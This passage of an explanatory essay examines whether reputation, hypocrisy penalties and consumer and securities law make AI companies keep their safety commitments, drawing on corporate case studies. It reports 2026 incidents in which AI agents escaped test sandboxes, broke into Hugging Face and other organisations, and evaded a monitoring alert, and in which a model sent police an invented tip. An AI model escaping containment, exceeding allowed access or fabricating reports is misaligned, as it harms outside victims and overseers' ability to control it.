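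The White House commitments had the same weakness. Researchers can't easily repeat the study for AI, because nearly all the leading American companies signed, leaving few for comparison. AI companies also have no measure of danger comparable to the emissions that chemical plants had to report by law, whether or not they joined Responsible Care. The chemical study therefore gives reason to doubt that voluntary promises make AI companies safer, but it doesn't prove that they don't.

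The chemical industry's trade association later required its members to have outsiders certify their safety management. AI companies could do something similar through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The forum could publish a list of members that had missed a deadline and expel those that didn't catch up. If Mistral and Z.ai had belonged to a group with such a rule, their compliance would have been easy to judge, because the group would only have had to check whether each had published a document.

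## Does a good reputation soften the damage of a failure or add to it?

A company that keeps its safety commitments can still have an accident, and people may judge the accident by what the company has claimed about itself. Researchers have made two opposite predictions about how a good reputation affects that judgment. One, called reputation insurance, is that goodwill earned earlier softens the reaction to a later failure. The other, called a hypocrisy penalty, is that people put extra blame on someone who claimed to be better than they turned out to be.

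Either effect would change the bond model. In the earlier example, a company with a $2 billion reputation could save $1.2 billion by breaking a promise, so it keeps the promise if discovery is certain. If goodwill protected half of the reputation, the company would lose only $1 billion and would break the promise. If people instead came to trust it less than a company that had never claimed to be careful, it might lose $3 billion, and it would keep its promise if the chance of discovery was at least 40%.

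Decent evidence supports both predictions. A good reputation seems to protect a company most when the company harms strangers, and to hurt it most when the company lets down its own customers.

### Goodwill as insurance

Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, looked at 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. They measured how far each company's share price moved when the news came out, after allowing for the wider market. Companies that had done more for society at large, for example through charity, lost less value, but those that had treated their trading partners well did not.

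Their explanation is that people who think well of a company judge it less harshly when something goes wrong. Charity may be better evidence of good character than fair treatment of customers, because even a selfish company has reasons to treat its customers well. If this also holds for AI companies, research on catastrophic risks would limit the fall in a company's share price after a failure more than a reliable chatbot would.

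An AI company known for its work on keeping AI under control would look much more foolish if its own model escaped than a company known for giving to charity would if it broke a competition law, because only the escape would contradict what the company was known for.

Flammer (2013), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction*, studied a case closer to this one, where the goodwill and the failure both concerned the environment, using news about American public companies from 1980 to 2009. Share prices rose after reports that a company had behaved responsibly and fell after reports of harm, but they fell less if the company already had a good environmental record. The falls also grew larger over the decades, as people came to expect more of companies.

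### BP and the oil spill

A company can also buy goodwill through advertising. Between 2000 and 2008 the oil company BP adopted a green and yellow sun as its logo and the slogan "Beyond Petroleum." By 2008 a third of people in one survey thought BP was a green brand. In April 2010 a blowout sank the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and about 206 million gallons of oil leaked into the Gulf of Mexico. An official commission found that mistakes by BP and its contractors led to the blowout, and that many of their risky decisions had saved them time and money.

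*Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (Barrage, Chyn and Hastings, 2020) examined how American drivers reacted to the BP oil spill. The researchers compared BP petrol stations with stations in areas that had no BP station, using prices from about 5,500 stations. For sales, they had to rely on purchases made with a payment card that businesses give their drivers.

| | Change at BP stations relative to others |
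|---|---|
| Price, average while the well leaked | −1.1 cents a gallon |
| Price, worst month (May 2010) | −2.9 cents a gallon |
| Sales, average while the well leaked | −4.2% |
| Sales, worst month (June 2010) | −7.5% |

American stations were making only about 16 cents a gallon, so a fall of 2.9 cents took away up to 18% of their margin. Prices recovered after BP capped the well, though sales stayed low for the rest of the year.

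The punishment was milder where BP had advertised more. This alone doesn't show that advertising softened it, since BP might have advertised most where people already liked the company. To address this, Barrage and colleagues used the number of elections in each city. Political advertisements displace other advertisements, so cities that happened to hold more elections for mayor, governor and senator saw less of BP's campaign for reasons unrelated to BP.

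Using only these differences, they estimated that an extra $3.6 million of advertising in a city reduced the fall in price by 1.44 cents, enough to cancel the average fall. That is more than twice the $1.64 million the average city had received. They found no similar effect on sales, perhaps because people driving for work care less about the brand.

The advertising may also have helped BP keep its stations. Independent dealers own or lease most of them and can switch to another brand when their contracts allow. BP's share of stations fell by about 6% in cities that had seen little of its advertising, with no detectable fall in the others. Drivers who avoided BP were partly punishing these dealers, who had nothing to do with the well in the Gulf.

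Barrage and colleagues found signs that BP's green advertising protected the company more in places with many hybrid cars and members of environmental groups. A penalty for hypocrisy should have produced the opposite pattern, because it should have been clearest among drivers who cared about the environment and had believed BP. This part of the evidence is weaker, because the researchers couldn't use elections to separate the effects of two kinds of advertising. But BP's advertisements for individual stations and their shops gave no such protection in these places, so drivers weren't just responding to a familiar name.

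### What it means if advertising works

Forgiveness is sensible if a careful company has had bad luck. A company that has spent ten years earning trust through its conduct deserves some benefit of the doubt, and granting it gives other companies a reason to be careful too.

BP received this kind of forgiveness without earning it. Barrage and colleagues suspect that the advertising persuaded drivers to blame bad luck for a disaster that bad management did much to cause. They conclude that companies may have a reason to advertise themselves as green without improving their conduct. If AI safety works the same way, a company could get some protection from a safety campaign that costs much less than being safe.

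If a good reputation softened the damage of a failure, a careless company could earn the premium while nothing went wrong, then lose less of it after an accident. That would be a bigger problem for the bond model than a company with no reputation.

Drivers also punished BP mostly before they could know how much it was to blame. Public interest in the spill peaked in early June 2010, and prices recovered in the autumn, but the commission didn't publish its findings until 2011. An investigation into an AI accident would probably take months as well.

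Barrage and colleagues would rather fine or tax companies for harm than police their advertising. Regulators can ban a false claim about emissions more easily than a picture of the sun. An AI company's essays about the dangers of AI would be as hard to regulate as the picture, and most of them may be sincere.

### Why a good name can hurt

Car buyers seem less forgiving than petrol buyers. In *The Liability of Good Reputation*, Rhee and Haunschild (2006) studied recalls in the American car industry from 1975 to 1999 and found that carmakers with a reputation for quality suffered a larger market penalty after a recall than those without one. A defect is more surprising in a car from a company known for quality.

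The penalty was smaller for carmakers that had few equally reputable rivals and for those that specialised in a narrow range of cars. Anthropic might benefit from having few equally trusted rivals. The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute ranked it first, so a customer who left over a safety failure would struggle to find a company with a better reputation for safety.

People might also react differently to a disaster than to a minor fault. *A company's good reputation can be a bad thing* (2007) summarises research by Michelle Roehm and Michael Brady on how people judge well-known brands after a failure. Opinions of a strong brand could fall below those of a weak one, but the strong brand did better when the failure was severe. That fits BP's experience, although a bad product or poor service is very different from an oil spill.

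Car buyers can be disappointed without thinking anyone deceived them. A charge of hypocrisy is more personal because it implies deceit. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that we dislike hypocrites because they condemn bad behaviour in others to signal, falsely, that they behave well themselves.

Jordan and colleagues tested this by asking people to judge characters in short stories. In one online study, 619 people each read four stories, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. Characters who condemned a misdeed seemed more moral, and condemning it was more convincing than saying "I don't do that." When a character turned out to have done what they condemned, people judged them more harshly than a character who only lied about it.

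An AI company that calls its rivals reckless might therefore gain more trust than one that only describes its own precautions, and lose more trust if it turns out to be reckless too. Anthropic has often described its own precautions and called its rivals reckless.

People were much kinder to hypocrites who admitted their own misdeeds. Jordan told ZME Science (2017) that participants thought these "honest hypocrites" were no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. The risk reports in which Anthropic admits errors seem similarly honest. A confession may be less persuasive if a company makes it only when someone else is about to reveal the facts.

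### When the claim comes first

Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009), in *Corporate Hypocrisy*, gave people a company's statement about its social responsibility and a report of conduct that contradicted it. The company seemed more hypocritical when the statement came first. AI companies mostly publish their safety commitments before anything has gone wrong. That timing makes the commitments most useful to the public, but it also puts a company's image at the greatest risk if its conduct later contradicts them.

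Wagner and colleagues found two ways to soften the reaction. When the statement came first, the company seemed less hypocritical if the statement was abstract. Warning people in advance that the company might sometimes fall short also helped. Anthropic's prospectus and risk reports contain many such warnings.

The first remedy makes a company's promises harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI would have looked better in 2024 if it had promised "substantial" computing power for controlling superintelligence instead of 20%, because nobody could have said it fell short.

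Admitting in advance that a principle has exceptions can also hurt a reputation. Huppert and colleagues found that people who take a nuanced moral position, such as that lying is sometimes acceptable, can face harsher social penalties than hypocrites do, according to a summary by SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. This may help explain why companies like to sound absolute about safety. Dario Amodei's phrase "an obsession with safety and public benefit" sounds absolute, but it is too vague for anyone to say exactly when the company has contradicted it.

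All these experiments measured people's opinions rather than their purchases. The participants also knew for certain what the hypocrite or the company had done, whereas BP's customers had to guess whether the company was careless or unlucky. Customers who intensely disliked BP could still buy its petrol if its station was the nearest.

### Who does the punishing

Companies lose much more market value for cheating their investors than for polluting. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 companies that American regulators pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. When the truth came out, shareholders lost every dollar of inflated value plus about $3.08 more. Expected legal penalties explained only 36 cents of that extra loss. Karpoff and colleagues attributed the remaining $2.71 to the company's damaged reputation, which meant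 lower sales and more expensive borrowing.

In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) did a similar calculation for 478 breaches of environmental law between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell by about as much as the legal penalties would cost, so little or none of the fall could be attributed to lost reputation.

In both studies, reputational damage is the part of the loss that the researchers couldn't explain another way, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the contrast is very large and has a simple explanation. A bank that has lent money to a dishonest company can charge it more next time. People who live downstream of a dirty factory often buy nothing from it, so they can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere.

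Flammer's finding that share prices fall after environmental harm fits this explanation, since investors may expect a fine or lost customers without caring about the harm themselves. BP's case shows that customers sometimes punish a company for harming strangers, but during one of the largest oil spills in history they did so only mildly and for a few months.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that reputation will prevent an AI catastrophe. Suppose one company's model leaks its customers' files, and another's helps a criminal shut down a hospital that isn't a customer. The second failure is far worse, but the first company's customers have an obvious reason to leave, while the second's may still be happy with the product.

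A large enough catastrophe would hurt customers, staff and investors too, but their anger would come too late to make the company more careful. Employees are probably best placed to punish a company earlier on behalf of strangers.

Even when a failure harms customers, they may not punish the company enough. Jovanovic, in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, used share prices after recalls to estimate that reputation makes up 8.3% of a company's value. If the same were true of an AI company worth $1 trillion, it would have $83 billion of reputation to lose. That far exceeds the cost of any safety test, but a catastrophe could do far more damage.

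In Jovanovic's model, a reputation is also easy to rebuild. A company's prices and value fall after a recall, then rise steadily until the next defect. The market delivers only 26% of the benefit possible if companies always made the right effort. Jovanovic proposes taxing each recall and paying the companies a steady subsidy, so that they lose more from every failure without going out of business.

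A tax on AI incidents would be harder to run than a tax on recalls. Regulators can easily count recalls, but they often learn of an AI incident only because the company reports it. A company that had to pay for each report might stop looking for incidents.

### When each prediction holds

The studies cover different industries and measure different reactions, so nobody can say exactly where insurance ends and the penalty begins. The pattern they suggest is roughly this:

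| | Goodwill is more likely to protect | Past claims are more likely to hurt |
|---|---|---|
| **Victims** | Strangers | Customers or investors |
| **Cause** | Could be bad luck | Clearly the company's own choice |
| **Earlier claims** | General and positive | Specific, or critical of others |
| **Earlier admissions** | The company said it might fall short | The company hid its faults |
| **Rivals** | Few have an equally good name | Many do |

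A good reputation can both soften the damage of a failure and add to it. *Well Known or Well Liked?*, a study of reputation at the start of a crisis, contrasts Tesla with Volkswagen. Tesla's shares lost about 30% of their value after a video showed one of its cars on fire, but reached new highs within months. Volkswagen also had a good reputation before its emissions scandal, but it suffered badly. A fire might be an accident, whereas Volkswagen deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests.

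Most AI failures will be harder to classify. When a model does something its makers didn't intend, they can honestly say they are surprised. It is then more useful to ask whether they should have seen it coming, but the answer depends on warnings and test results that only the company has.

Audiences can also disagree about the same accident. A customer might forgive a company that has always been open about its faults, while a safety campaigner might take the accident as proof that the company should never have built the model. An overall measure, such as a change in sales, would hide this difference.

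### Rivals can share the blame

Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues estimated in *Firms and Collective Reputation* that Volkswagen's scandal also reduced American sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart by about 105,000 vehicles. These brands probably gained some of Volkswagen's lost customers, but they lost more because buyers trusted German carmakers less as a group.

Buyers' reaction was partly fair. Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz and Smart cars, agreed in 2020 to pay $1.5 billion to settle American claims that it too had cheated on diesel emissions. Customers who can't inspect a product may reasonably suspect that similar companies behave alike.

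AI companies are at least as easy to lump together. They train similar models in similar ways, hire from one another and make similar promises. If one company's accident makes people distrust AI in general, a careful rival loses trust over a failure it could not have prevented. The careless company also bears less of the damage from its own failure, which makes the bond smaller.

A shared reputation does give companies a reason to watch each other, as chemical companies tried to do through Responsible Care.

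Reputation can also affect when companies admit a failure. Carlist.my's *Study Shows Manufacturers Delay Recalls Until They Can Do It Together* describes research on 3,117 American car recalls between 1966 and 2013. About 73% came in clusters, which on average lasted 34 days and included 7.6 recalls after the first. George Ball, one of the researchers, said carmakers' share prices fall much less when they cluster recalls, whether or not they do it consciously. The first company to announce a recall attracts the most attention, so each has a reason to wait for another.

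### OpenAI and Hugging Face

AI companies also made a cluster of disclosures in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The models had found a previously unknown flaw in the isolated test environment and used it to reach the internet.

Sam Altman called the breach of Hugging Face by an OpenAI model "a significant security incident," according to Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was surprisingly kind. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that he praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret." Hugging Face's business depends on sharing AI openly, so the incident supported an argument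 Delangue already wanted to make.

Fortune (2026) reported that more details emerged slowly, while security researchers and people across the industry pressed OpenAI to explain what had happened. By the end of July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had reached more outside organisations than it first said, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

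The most damaging detail came out on 26 August, when Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to AI agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided they didn't need to stop the test.

The break-in could have looked like bad luck with a new technology in July, but it looked more like a bad decision when the public learned of the June alert. Delangue praised OpenAI five weeks before then, so his reaction is weak evidence of how people judge a company once they know what it knew.

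### Anthropic's turn

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, that Claude had broken into three organisations. Anthropic said it hadn't known about the incidents until it looked, which is an innocent explanation for timing that resembles the clustering of car recalls.

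In each case Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because an outside partner had set up the test machines incorrectly. Anthropic could have blamed the partner, but said it would fix the problems "as if the responsibility were ours alone," according to CyberScoop.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic said that it had wanted to disclose quickly and that its first search had missed some of the records. It found the gap in August while gathering records to share with METR, and then discovered a fourth break-in, from January. It went on to search about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The outside review helped before METR had read the records, because preparing for it made Anthropic look again.

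### The false police tip

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a much less serious set of failures. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a basic software flaw, got around restrictions on data, and submitted forms on real websites. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had briefed the White House and told every government agency involved.

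The case that attracted the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told it not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not prohibited submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

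The tip did little direct harm, since the website had marked it as spam and investigators never received it. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it. The police called the delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable." Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes a statement in which they reminded technology companies that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families." Landymore's (2026) article was headlined *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*.

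| | OpenAI's break-in | Anthropic's false tip |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Models hacked Hugging Face and others | A model sent police an invented tip |
| First event | Internal alert on 27 June | Tip on 18 July |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 9 October |
| Victim's reaction | Praised OpenAI's cooperation | Called the delay "unacceptable" |

Anthropic therefore got a harsher response from the victim of a much smaller failure. But the police had good reasons to be angry whatever Anthropic's reputation. A false tip can waste detectives' time and raise a family's hopes, and Anthropic took almost three months to report it. Police would probably have been just as angry with a company that had never mentioned safety, so their response is weak evidence of a penalty for hypocrisy.

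*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which condemned Anthropic, is better evidence of a hypocrisy penalty. Its signatories said they had singled out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company. One of them, Thomas Wolf, co-founded Hugging Face, and he signed four months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But the statement was also about racing and lobbying, so he may have had reasons unrelated to Anthropic's or OpenAI's accidents.

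Customers don't seem to have punished either company much. Both disclosed break-ins between July and September. Anthropic's sales still rose in that period, but Mowshowitz thinks its competitive position weakened relative to OpenAI's, even though OpenAI's break-in had received far more attention. This roughly fits the research on pollution, because most of the people harmed were not the companies' customers. The lawsuit and government inquiries that followed may cost the companies more.

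Anthropic responded to its failures by changing how it runs tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that blocks a model's attempt to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. After the false tip, the company also cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

The Philadelphia police would probably never have noticed the tip among their spam if Anthropic hadn't told them. A company that searches millions of records for its own mistakes will find more than one that doesn't, and will get more bad press. If people judge companies by the number of incidents they report, a company can protect its reputation by searching less. The police's complaint about the delay gives a company a reason to search sooner, but only if it expects someone else to find out.

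## When safety claims become grounds for legal action

The Philadelphia police could only complain about Anthropic's false tip, but regulators and investors can sue, and they often use a company's own statements against it. The company may have misled people by calling its product safe, or it may have called the product dangerous, in which case it will struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

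When four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November 2026, they relied on the companies' warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and similar remarks by Sam Altman and Elon Musk. The groups agree with the warnings ("Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong") and want a court to stop the companies because they are continuing despite knowing the danger.

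The groups may fail because private plaintiffs can use this California law only if they lost money or property through the conduct they complain about. Anthropic had expected such lawsuits. It told investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation," as quoted in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026).

### What counts as deceiving a customer

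The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Since 1983 its policy has been that a practice is deceptive if it has three elements:

- **A misleading claim.** The company said something, or left something out, that is likely to mislead people. The commission doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone.
- **A reasonable consumer.** The claim would mislead someone acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the company aimed it at a particular group, such as parents or hospital managers, the commission considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
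- **Materiality.** The claim is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

Suppose an AI company advertises that outside experts test all its models, then releases one they never tested. The claim is false, and a customer such as a hospital manager would reasonably take it literally. The US Federal Trade Commission usually presumes that an explicit claim is material, since companies rarely pay to advertise things that customers don't care about.

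It is harder to show that a safety promise was material to a customer's decision to buy when the promise protects people other than the customer. A hospital might buy the same model whether or not the developer guards against bioweapons. But Anthropic has told investors that its safety-focused positioning attracts customers, so it would struggle to argue later that customers ignored safety.

The commission also expects a company to have good evidence for a factual claim before making it. A developer that says its model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, without having tested this, could therefore face legal action even if the claim turns out to be true.

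In 2024 the FTC applied these rules to Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-based security scanners to schools. It accused Evolv of exaggerating how well the scanners detected weapons while ignoring harmless items. In the settlement, Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts, but it paid no fine.

The lack of a fine is typical, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. It can fine a company that breaks an earlier order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. An AI company might therefore pay little in its first FTC case, but face a large fine if a later false claim violated the order from that case.

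This law can also make voluntary commitments enforceable. A company that tells customers it follows a voluntary scheme's rules when it doesn't may be deceiving them. The White House commitments of 2023 carried no penalties, so a deception case is one of the few ways a regulator could punish a company for ignoring them.

### The commission's inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had begun the inquiry that summer, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The day before the FTC's confirmation, technology leaders had signed a self-regulatory accord on AI at the White House, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026).

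In October the commission sent each of the two companies a 50-page demand for documents. The demand covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Investigators could use the marketing materials and incident records to compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew at the time.

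On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. To Curi, this appeared to confirm the company's warning that it would face more government scrutiny than its rivals. But a spokesperson said, without naming them, that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

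The public does not yet know which safety claims, if any, investigators think were false. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that early reports of the inquiry did not describe any specific conduct under examination. When the FTC confirmed the subpoenas two weeks later, it declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

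The inquiry might instead concern unfair practices, which the commission can also act against. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh, so a company could break this rule without making any claims about safety.

### Puffery and four disasters

Investors can sue a company that misleads them about something important to its value. The company's usual defence is that the statement was puffery, which is praise too vague to sue over because no reasonable investor would rely on it. The "commitment" to AI safety on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus is probably puffery, but a statement that the company had tested a particular model for a particular danger would be too specific to count as puffery.

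Courts may also treat a vague assurance as grounds for legal action if the company repeats it to calm investors worried about that subject, or if its managers know facts that plainly contradict it.

After disasters in mining, oil and aviation, companies have faced claims under these rules that they misled investors. The table gives one important statement from each case and how much the company or its later owner paid to settle.

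| Company | Disaster | What it said | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massey Energy | Mine explosion in 2010 that killed 29 people | Its accident rate was better than the industry average | $265 million |
| BP | Oil rig blowout in 2010 that killed 11 people | About 5,000 barrels a day were leaking | $525 million to the regulator, $175 million to investors |
| Vale | Dam collapse in 2019 that killed 270 people | All its dams had certificates of stability | $55.9 million |
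| Boeing | Crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people | The 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies" | $200 million |

Massey Energy had often told investors that its coal mines were safe. After the explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, investors accused it of understating its accident rate and hiding serious violations. A federal judge let their case go ahead in 2012, and the company that had bought Massey later settled it.

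Prosecutors also charged Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, with lying to investors, partly over a statement after the explosion that Massey did not condone safety violations. In 2015 a jury acquitted him of those charges but convicted him of conspiring to break mine safety rules. Criminal charges require stronger proof than lawsuits do, and a statement about what a company condones is harder to disprove than an accident rate.

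Investors sued BP over statements it made before and after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. Before the blowout, BP had promoted a new safety management system. The investors said BP hadn't made clear that the system did not cover rigs owned by contractors, such as the Deepwater Horizon. A judge dismissed claims based on several of BP's more general statements but let claims based on some of the specific ones proceed.

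The investors who bought shares before the blowout failed to win permission to sue as a group. An appeals court agreed in 2015 that some of them might have bought the shares even knowing the true risk. AI investors could face the same difficulty, since people who bought Anthropic's shares had read that its technology might threaten humanity and bought them anyway.

BP paid a penalty for what it told investors after the Deepwater Horizon spill. It said about 5,000 barrels of oil a day were leaking, although its internal estimates were far higher. Government scientists later put the flow at more than 50,000. A figure like this is much easier to prove wrong than a claim about a company's approach to safety.

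Vale, a Brazilian mining company, said in its sustainability reports that all its dams had certificates of stability. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Vale of obtaining some of those certificates by manipulating safety audits. An AI company could do something similar if it pressed an evaluator for a favourable report and then advertised the result.

Boeing made its claim in November 2018, a few weeks after the first 737 MAX crash. According to the SEC, Boeing had already decided internally that the aircraft's flight control software was a safety problem and was planning to change it. Without that context, the claim sounds like ordinary boasting. Boeing's former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid a further $1 million, and neither he nor the company admitted wrongdoing.

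None of these cases ended with a court ruling that a safety claim had defrauded investors, because the companies settled first. Some of the settlements were also too small to deter a big company. Boeing settled for $200 million, less than its average daily revenue in 2018, and the money was for misled investors rather than the families of the people who died.

### What changed when Anthropic filed its prospectus

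Anthropic talked about catastrophic risk for years without much legal danger. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (September 2026) argued that this candour had done the company unusually little harm and had even helped it stand out. In a prospectus, the same words would be formal statements to people deciding whether to buy shares.

It was already illegal for Anthropic to defraud its private investors, but to win an ordinary fraud case, investors have to show that the company deceived them deliberately or recklessly. People who buy shares sold under a prospectus can sue over an important false statement in it even if the company made an honest mistake. They can also sue the directors and the banks that sold the shares, who have to show that they checked the document with reasonable care to avoid liability.

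Congress also protects some forecasts by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings, but this protection doesn't cover forecasts made in a company's first share sale. Anthropic can still argue that it made clear in its warnings how uncertain its predictions were.

Investors who sue over a prospectus can generally recover only their losses below the original sale price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, so someone who bought in the sale and sold at the low of $73.85 lost $9.15 a share. If everyone who bought in the $81.3 billion public sale had done the same, they would have lost about $9 billion. But the shares closed at $91.88 on 4 December, so an investor who still held them had no loss to claim. Anthropic could also reduce any award by showing that something other than the prospectus, such as falling enthusiasm for AI, had caused the loss.

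State of AI expected Anthropic's prospectus to describe catastrophe mostly as a matter of regulation, reputation and liability. The prospectus did cover those dangers, but it also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," as Nolan reported. Playing the danger down would have been risky, because a lawyer could have contrasted the prospectus with a recent public statement by Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research. He had said that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence."

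### When a risk has already happened

A long list of warnings protects a company only if the warnings are accurate. If a company writes that something "could" happen when it already has, the warning can mislead investors, who will assume it hasn't happened yet.

A company can face legal action for telling investors that a problem is only a risk when it has already occurred. Facebook told investors that people might misuse its users' data, although it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused data about millions of them. It paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 to settle the case. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had found a flaw that exposed users' data but referred investors to its earlier, general warnings about such risks. It settled a lawsuit over this for $350 million in 2024.

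Courts disagree on how to read these warnings. One federal appeals court said in 2015 that investors don't expect a list of risks to tell them what has already gone wrong. Other courts have been stricter. The Supreme Court took up Facebook's case in 2024 but dismissed it without deciding the question.

Anthropic described some dangers as already present, saying that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques and that criminals had used AI in major cyberattacks. It described other dangers as possibilities. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes the company's warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention."

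By then, Claude had broken into four organisations during tests and sent the police a false tip. An investor's lawyer might argue that the risk had already come true. Anthropic could answer that these incidents were not "at scale," and that it had announced them all before it filed. The second answer is stronger, because it is hard to argue that Anthropic hid incidents that had been in the newspapers.

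The greater legal danger would be an incident that Anthropic knew about but had not disclosed when it sold the shares. This gives the company a selfish reason to publish bad news quickly, but not to search its records for more.

### State laws written for AI

Consumer and securities law cover only claims that matter to customers or investors. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk, regardless of who relies on the statements. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

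Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also follow the safety frameworks they publish and must not mislead anyone about whether they do. The law doesn't punish a false statement that a developer made in good faith and that was reasonable at the time. This protects a developer that tested a model properly but was wrong about it.

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The embarrassment of an official finding of a violation might hurt a company known for safety more than the fine would.

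The first prominent accusation came in February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high. The group said that, because of this rating, OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards in case the model acted against its developers' wishes, and that OpenAI hadn't used them.

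OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act on its own for long periods. It said it was confident it had obeyed the law, but conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed. The dispute exposed a weakness in the law, since a developer that writes its own framework can benefit from unclear wording.

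New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most reports in California. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, including a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones.

A similar Illinois law begins at the same time, and from 2028 it will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law with such a requirement. Until the audits begin, officials will depend mainly on leaks, whistleblowers and the companies' own reports to learn whether a developer followed its framework.

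### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. He relied on two older laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances, which are activities that interfere with a whole community's rights. SB 53 might have suited the case poorly. For example, its reporting rules define losing control of a model as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, and the attack hurt nobody physically.

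Bonta's case under the unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, relies partly on what OpenAI said about safety. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely. The state says these assurances misled people because OpenAI broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

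These claims are more specific than a general commitment to safety. A court can examine whether anyone was monitoring the agents and how staff responded to the alert on 27 June. OpenAI might reply that it did monitor its models but made a bad decision about one alert. Whether that defence works could depend on how strongly the company had described its monitoring.

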